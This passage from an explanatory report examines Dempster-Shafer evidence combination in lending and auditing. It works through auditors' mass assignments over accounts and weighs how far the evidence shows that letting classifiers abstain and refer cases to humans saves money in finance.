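If the lender split the "good or bad" mass evenly to get a single probability, both applicants would come out at 50%, even though their masses differ. The standard version of the rule removes the conflict and scales up the remaining masses, as shown in the last column. This hides how strongly the evidence disagreed.

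The auditing proposal assigns the masses to sets of financial accounts that an auditor considers relevant, rather than to verdicts such as "normal" or "suspicious". With formal concept analysis, each set of accounts gives its own way of grouping a company's transactions. Boersma, Manoorkar and colleagues describe the method in *Flexible categorization using formal concept analysis and Dempster-Shafer theory* (2025), which first appeared as a preprint in 2024.

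In one example, the first auditor puts 0.6 on tax alone and 0.4 on all six accounts. The second puts 0.5 on tax alone, 0.3 on tax and revenue, and 0.2 on all six. The third puts 0.9 on tax, revenue and other expenses, and 0.1 on all six. Combining the three auditors' figures gives 0.8 for tax alone and less than 0.01 for all six.

An auditor who doesn't know which accounts matter puts mass on all six. This favours the most detailed grouping, in which the method is more likely to flag an entry as unusual. The uncertain auditor therefore gets more false alarms but misses less, which is sensible if a flag only prompts someone to look. If two auditors chose accounts with nothing in common, there would be conflict, and the standard rule would remove it here too. This never happens in the example because every auditor includes tax.

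The proposal therefore represents ignorance and conflict about what to look at, but leaves open how to represent them in the verdict on an entry. Its example uses 12 invented business processes, and the paper has no real data. *Outlier detection using flexible categorisation and interrogative agendas* (2023) tests a program built on the same ideas and reports that it performs about as well as common methods on standard data sets. That is encouraging for a method that can explain its results, but it doesn't show that an audit would catch more errors or fraud.

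### How much of the claim for finance rests on measured losses

None of these studies measures how much money a working lender, bank or auditor saved because a program refused to decide. The loan experiments in Russia and on Kaggle used data on real borrowers, but they measured how well programs ranked them. The fraud studies measure losses, but with simulated analysts or simulated payments. The argument from costs applies to finance and does not depend on medicine, but whether the costs and error rates make refusal worthwhile remains largely untested.

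The analogy with medicine is also weaker than it looks, particularly for lending. A doctor who receives a refused case can often order a scan or biopsy that nearly settles it. A loan officer has no such test, because repayment depends partly on future events such as illness or job loss. Fraud detection is closer to medicine, because the payment is already either genuine or fraudulent, and an analyst can often find out which by phoning the account holder. The case for refusal is therefore stronger in fraud detection than in lending, as long as someone has time to phone.

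A lender could directly measure the benefit of letting its program refuse to decide. It could randomly assign the undecided applications to loan officers or an automatic rule, approve a small random sample of those that either would decline, and then compare defaults, lost customers and staff time. It would have to wait for the results until the loans had had time to default.
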